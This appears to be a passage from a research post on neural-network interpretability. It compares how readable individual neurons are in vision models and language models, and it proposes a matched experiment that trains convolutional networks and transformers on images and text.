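
The residual stream affects what a layer receives as input. Each layer of InceptionV1 reads channels that have already passed through a ReLU, so a later channel can combine earlier clean ones. A transformer MLP reads the residual stream, where features may already be in superposition, in which case its neurons' inputs already contain interference. ResNet-50 also has a residual stream, but it applies a ReLU after each block, which preserves a privileged basis. In the tests by Zimmermann and colleagues, it was about as readable as the other networks, so a residual stream by itself probably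 does little harm to the readability of a unit's strongest activations, though one without a privileged basis might do more.

Attention is an unlikely cause of the small gap between GoogLeNet and the vision transformer, because ConvNeXt has no attention and also scored below GoogLeNet. Attention is harder to rule out in language models, because it lets an early MLP neuron respond to combinations of distant words, which gives the neuron more available features, and because a language model without attention would differ in many other ways.

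The training objective is the hardest difference to remove. A classifier and CLIP are trained on different tasks, but both summarize a whole image. A network that predicted each part of an image from the parts before it would be closer to a language model, and might need to represent many details that a classifier can ignore.

Greater width did little to stop features from sharing neurons in the networks tested. Zimmermann and colleagues included a ResNet-50 with wider layers and networks with between 7 and 89 million parameters, and found that interpretability did not improve with size. In ordinary language models with 1 to 64 layers, the share of interpretable neurons stayed near 35%.

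Elhage and colleagues saw one possible reason when they compared language models of different sizes. A neuron for hexadecimal text in a small model seemed to split into several neurons in a larger one, including one for the character "3" in hexadecimal text. Larger models apparently use some of their extra neurons for finer distinctions, so they remain short of neurons. One would expect this if text has very many features worth representing. Extra size didn't help in vision networks either, which suggests that images may also have many such features, at least beyond the early layers, although top images alone can't confirm it.

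### The missing comparison

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains matched convolutional networks and transformers on both images and text and measures their neurons in the same way. A partial version wouldn't require any training. ViT-B, a common vision transformer, and GPT-2 Small, a language model, both have 12 layers with 3,072 GeLU neurons in each MLP. Researchers could have the same judge rate both sets of neurons over their whole activation range. The two networks differ in their training objectives, but not in most of the other ways discussed above.

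Filling all four cells would require training new networks. To give images and text the same training objective, researchers could convert images into sequences of codes from a fixed vocabulary, as some image generators do. They could then train a convolutional network and a transformer on each kind of data to predict the next code or token, with the same width, activation function and type of residual stream. To test density separately, they could train another pair on text restricted to the 1,000 most common words. If density matters, neurons should become more monosemantic in both architectures.

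The main drawback is that each code stands for a whole patch of pixels, so the network would never have to detect the edges and curves that early channels are best known for. Predicting pixels directly would keep those features, but the sequences would be much longer. A 64×64 image has 4,096 pixels, compared with 64 codes if each code covers 8×8 pixels. Small images would probably be enough, since edges and curves fit easily into them.
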